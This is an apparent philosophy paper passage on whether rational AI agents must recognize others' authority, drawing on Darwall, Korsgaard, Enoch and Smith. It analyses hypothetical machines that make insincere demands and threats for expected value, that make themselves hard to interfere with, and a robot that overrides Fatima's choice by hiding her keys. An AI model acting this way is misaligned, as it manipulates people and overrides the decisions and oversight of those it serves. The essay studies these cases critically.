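Making threats doesn't require an agent to recognize anyone else's authority either. If a delivery robot needs a man to move out of a doorway and says it will call the police, it gives him a reason to move, but it presupposes only that he would dislike talking to them. A bargain is similar if both sides perform at once, as when the robot offers the man a parcel tray to sit on somewhere else. Each side needs to know what the other wants but doesn't have to think that the other has authority.

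The robot could also talk as though it had rights. Suppose that getting the man to move is worth 10, and that it has three things it could say:

| What the robot says | Chance that he moves | Cost in bad feeling | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you please move?" | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| "Move, or I'll call the police." | 90% | 3 | 6 |
| "You have no right to stand there." | 80% | 0 | 8 |

An outcome-optimizer chooses to make a demand because people respond to demands. It doesn't need to believe what it says. Darwall could fairly point out that insincere demands work only because other people make sincere ones. But relying on sincere demands doesn't commit the optimizer to the equality of persons, just as relying on genuine banknotes doesn't commit a forger to redeeming any. If someone accuses the optimizer of hypocrisy, it can weigh the accusation as a bad consequence of making the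 demand.

Promises are harder to imitate, since nobody will rely on an agent that breaks its word whenever that is best. Bostrom suggests that an agent might therefore adopt a new final goal of honoring its past commitments, and let others verify that it has done so. Machines that could change their goals openly might enforce deals among themselves this way. This is a more thorough way for an agent to bind itself, and it would make a machine very dependable. But the machine would want to have a record of keeping its commitments, which is different from recognizing that it owes something to the other party. Depending on how it had specified the goal, it might insist on delivering forty chairs to a customer who had released it from the order.

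### Opting out

Korsgaard asks why anyone has to enter the practice of making demands. Darwall cites psychological pressures to do so, and observes that even Stalin resented others and rationalized his actions. Darwall concedes that these pressures don't make it incoherent to stay out of the practice. A machine without human emotions might not be subject to them.

Darwall nevertheless thinks that someone who never made or accepted demands would fail to appreciate reasons that the rest of us can confirm from a more comprehensive point of view, which includes hers. One can object that this treats a different kind of agent as a defective agent of our kind. A mole isn't defective because it can't fly, and a defender of Darwall's view has to explain why a reasoner who never makes or accepts demands is any different.

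One possible explanation is that the reasons exist whether or not the naive reasoner takes part. This seems to be Darwall's view, since he says that even universal disrespect couldn't destroy anyone's dignity. The naive reasoner would then be missing something real, as a color-blind man is. But a color-blind man can discover that others see a difference he doesn't, because they consistently sort socks that look identical to him into the same two piles. The naive reasoner can observe that people agree about who may give orders to whom, but he can explain this agreement by their upbringing. The argument about what demands presuppose doesn't help him, because it shows only what people who make demands have to accept.

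Darwall's condition on demands creates a further difficulty for his theory here. If the naive reasoner is able to accept someone's authority and act on it but never has, Darwall can say that he is ignoring reasons that apply to him. But if the reasoner can respond only to the value of outcomes, then by Darwall's own condition it makes no sense to hold him responsible for ignoring Fatima's claim. Whether the reasoner is mistaken or merely different therefore depends on what he is capable of. An outcome-optimizer, as defined here, can't respond to claims, but human beings who behave like the naive reasoner nearly always can, which is presumably why it seems so natural to say that he has got something wrong.

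Korsgaard's view avoids this problem for any agent who reflects on its reasons, because no agent can opt out of answering to itself. But other people need the agent to answer to them as well, and Korsgaard too relies on the practice that Darwall describes to secure that.

### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch has a more general objection to constitutivism. Suppose constitutivists prove that being an agent commits one to some norm. Enoch imagines somebody who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the feature that commits agents to the norm. Constitutivists now seem to need a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and they can't get it from the norms of agency. Silverstein explains the point with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. The correct move may be to advance the rook, but the player ought to get out of the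 building.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that even asking whether to be an agent is an exercise of agency. Chess is different, because a player who stops to consider whether to go on playing is no longer making chess moves, though she is still acting for reasons. So if the shmagent is really arguing with us, he is already an agent, and if he isn't really arguing, his words mean no more than a parrot's.

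Enoch also imagines someone who can't stop being an agent but acts half-heartedly, without accepting the aims of agency. Ferrero replies that a person can go through the motions of chess because she is really doing something else, such as humoring a man with a gun. But going through the motions of agency as a whole would itself be something she did intentionally, for a reason.

Silverstein thinks Ferrero is nearly right but shouldn't call agency inescapable, because people escape it every time they fall asleep. He says an agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, for instance when deciding whether to have a general anesthetic or to jump on a grenade to save her comrades. The norms of agency determine the answer, and they keep their authority even if the answer is that she should stop being an agent. But a non-agent cannot ask whether it has a reason to become an agent, because only something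 that can act on reasoning has reasons to act. Silverstein says we could just as well declare that rocks perform "ractions", and nobody would look for reasons for those. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* likewise argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent.

Ferrero accepts that his reply disarms the skeptic without refuting him, and that beings who are truly indifferent to the standards of agency can exist. He says only that such beings raise no rational challenge. This may be all that a theory of reasons needs. But Bob's difficulty with the machine is that it operated on him, not that it out-argued him. He still has the tube even if constitutivists conclude that the machine was a shmagent and had no reasons at all.

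Ferrero and Silverstein both doubt that a shmagent would behave much like an agent. Silverstein thinks it would at best resemble an animal driven by its desires, and Ferrero sees no basis for expecting any systematic similarity. Neither was considering machines that learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is a systematic reason to expect them to sound like agents whether or not they are. Skill at planning also doesn't obviously depend on the features Korsgaard thinks essential to agency, and a constitutivist who wants to reassure Bob would have to show that it does.

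### Desires to help and not to interfere

Michael Smith has tried to derive moral requirements from a much thinner idea of agency, closer to Bostrom's. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, hopes to show that people would choose to act morally if they were able to respond rationally to their circumstances and did so. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, sets out the derivation, which runs as follows, with an invented mother as the example:

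1. The concept of an agent, like that of a toaster or a burglar, includes standards for being a good one. A good agent is able to know the world and to realize its final desires in it.
2. These two abilities can conflict. A mother who wants, for its own sake, to believe that her son is innocent may be able to satisfy this desire only by ignoring the evidence.
3. The conflict disappears if she has a stronger final desire not to interfere with her own ability to form beliefs. Her mind is more coherent with this desire than without it, so an ideal agent would have it.
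4. For the same reason, an ideal agent wants not to interfere with her thinking in the future, and wants to make sure that she will still be able to think.
5. She relies on other agents not to interfere with her, just as she relies on her later self. It would be arbitrary to care about her own capacities in this way and not about theirs.
6. What any agent has reason to do depends on what its ideal counterpart would want. So every agent has reason not to interfere with anyone's exercise of rational capacities, and to help others have such capacities.

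If this argument is right, even the sand-counter has reason to leave people's minds alone. But step 3 doesn't obviously apply to it. The sand-counter doesn't want to believe anything against the evidence, so it has no conflict that a new final desire would remove, and it already has an instrumental reason to keep its beliefs accurate.

Step 5 is harder to accept. My reliance on you gives me a reason to want you not to interfere with me, but it doesn't by itself give me a reason not to interfere with you. Smith appeals to consistency to get from the first to the second. The sand-counter could reply that it isn't treating like cases differently, because its later self will go on counting sand and the rest of us won't. Davis suggests that an agent's capacities could in principle come to depend on anybody, which would explain why its concern should extend to everyone. This is less persuasive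 for a machine that has made itself very hard to interfere with.

Other philosophers have criticized the derivation. According to *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, which defends Smith, Michael Bukowski objects that it relies on indefensible premises and can't show that an ideal agent's desires have any normative significance. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, Enoch calls the constitutivist hope natural and attractive but examines Smith's version of it critically.

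If the derivation succeeds, Rob's two requirements conflict, because hiding Fatima's keys would interfere with her exercise of her capacities, but losing her hearing would damage her capacity to know the world. Davis argues that not interfering has priority, at least as a presumption and perhaps always, so Rob should not hide the keys. For example, Davis has been told that he would know the world better if he learned some econometrics, but he very much wants never to spend a summer doing so. Forcing him to learn it would develop one of his capacities by overriding another.

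Davis adds that the requirements are agent-relative, so Rob may not hide Fatima's keys to stop two other men from hiding someone else's. If she asks him to hide them, he presumably isn't interfering with her. If Rob met Smith's standard, he would therefore conform to her claim very reliably.

It is less clear that Rob would recognize Fatima's claim. If he hid the keys anyway, Smith could say that Rob had fallen short as an agent, as a toaster that burns the bread falls short as a toaster. Fatima could point this out, but so could anyone else, and the standard doesn't give her in particular the power to forgive him. Smith could add that making and waiving claims is one of the rational capacities that Rob must not interfere with. The requirement would then have nearly the same content as her claim, but this still wouldn't explain why Rob owes it to her to comply.

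Smith's more recent work doesn't supply this either. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he argues that anyone who reflects on what she can know will find that she exists and is an agent in a causally ordered world, and that this subjects her to deontological requirements. He describes the resulting theory as one that has been "consequentialized", so the familiar question of whose claim a low-ranking outcome violates would arise here too.

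### Orthogonality without the naive reasoner

If the naive practical reasoner is possible, an agent can be rational in a fairly full sense without recognizing anyone's claims. This removes one obstacle to the orthogonality thesis but doesn't establish it. The naive reasoner tries to perceive what is really valuable, and if he perceives it well, he won't spend his life counting sand. Rationality could therefore still rule out a great many goals, even if it doesn't require respect for authority.

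If Korsgaard is right and he isn't possible, the thesis can still be true. Something could plan and predict extremely well without governing itself in her sense, even if she declined to call it an agent. The thesis would be in doubt only if nothing could plan that well without also acquiring the commitments she describes, and none of these arguments shows this. The thesis also allows a very intelligent machine to care about honoring people's claims, though it gives no reason to expect that intelligence alone would make a machine care about them.

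### Good values and nobody's authority

The naive reasoner also shows that an agent can have excellent values without recognizing that anyone has authority over it. Suppose he perceives value perfectly and has no selfish interests. He knows exactly how bad it would be for Fatima to lose her hearing, how much the concert means to her, and how much it matters that she run her own life, and he gives all of this its proper weight. When she tells him to leave her keys alone, he takes her words into account in deciding what to do.

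Designers who feared the sand-counter might be delighted, with good reason, to have built this machine instead. But they couldn't make it recognize Fatima's claim by improving its perception of value, which is already perfect. They would have to get it to accept that some decisions are hers even when it knows better, and that it is accountable to her if it takes one of them away. A machine with much worse judgment about concerts could accept both.
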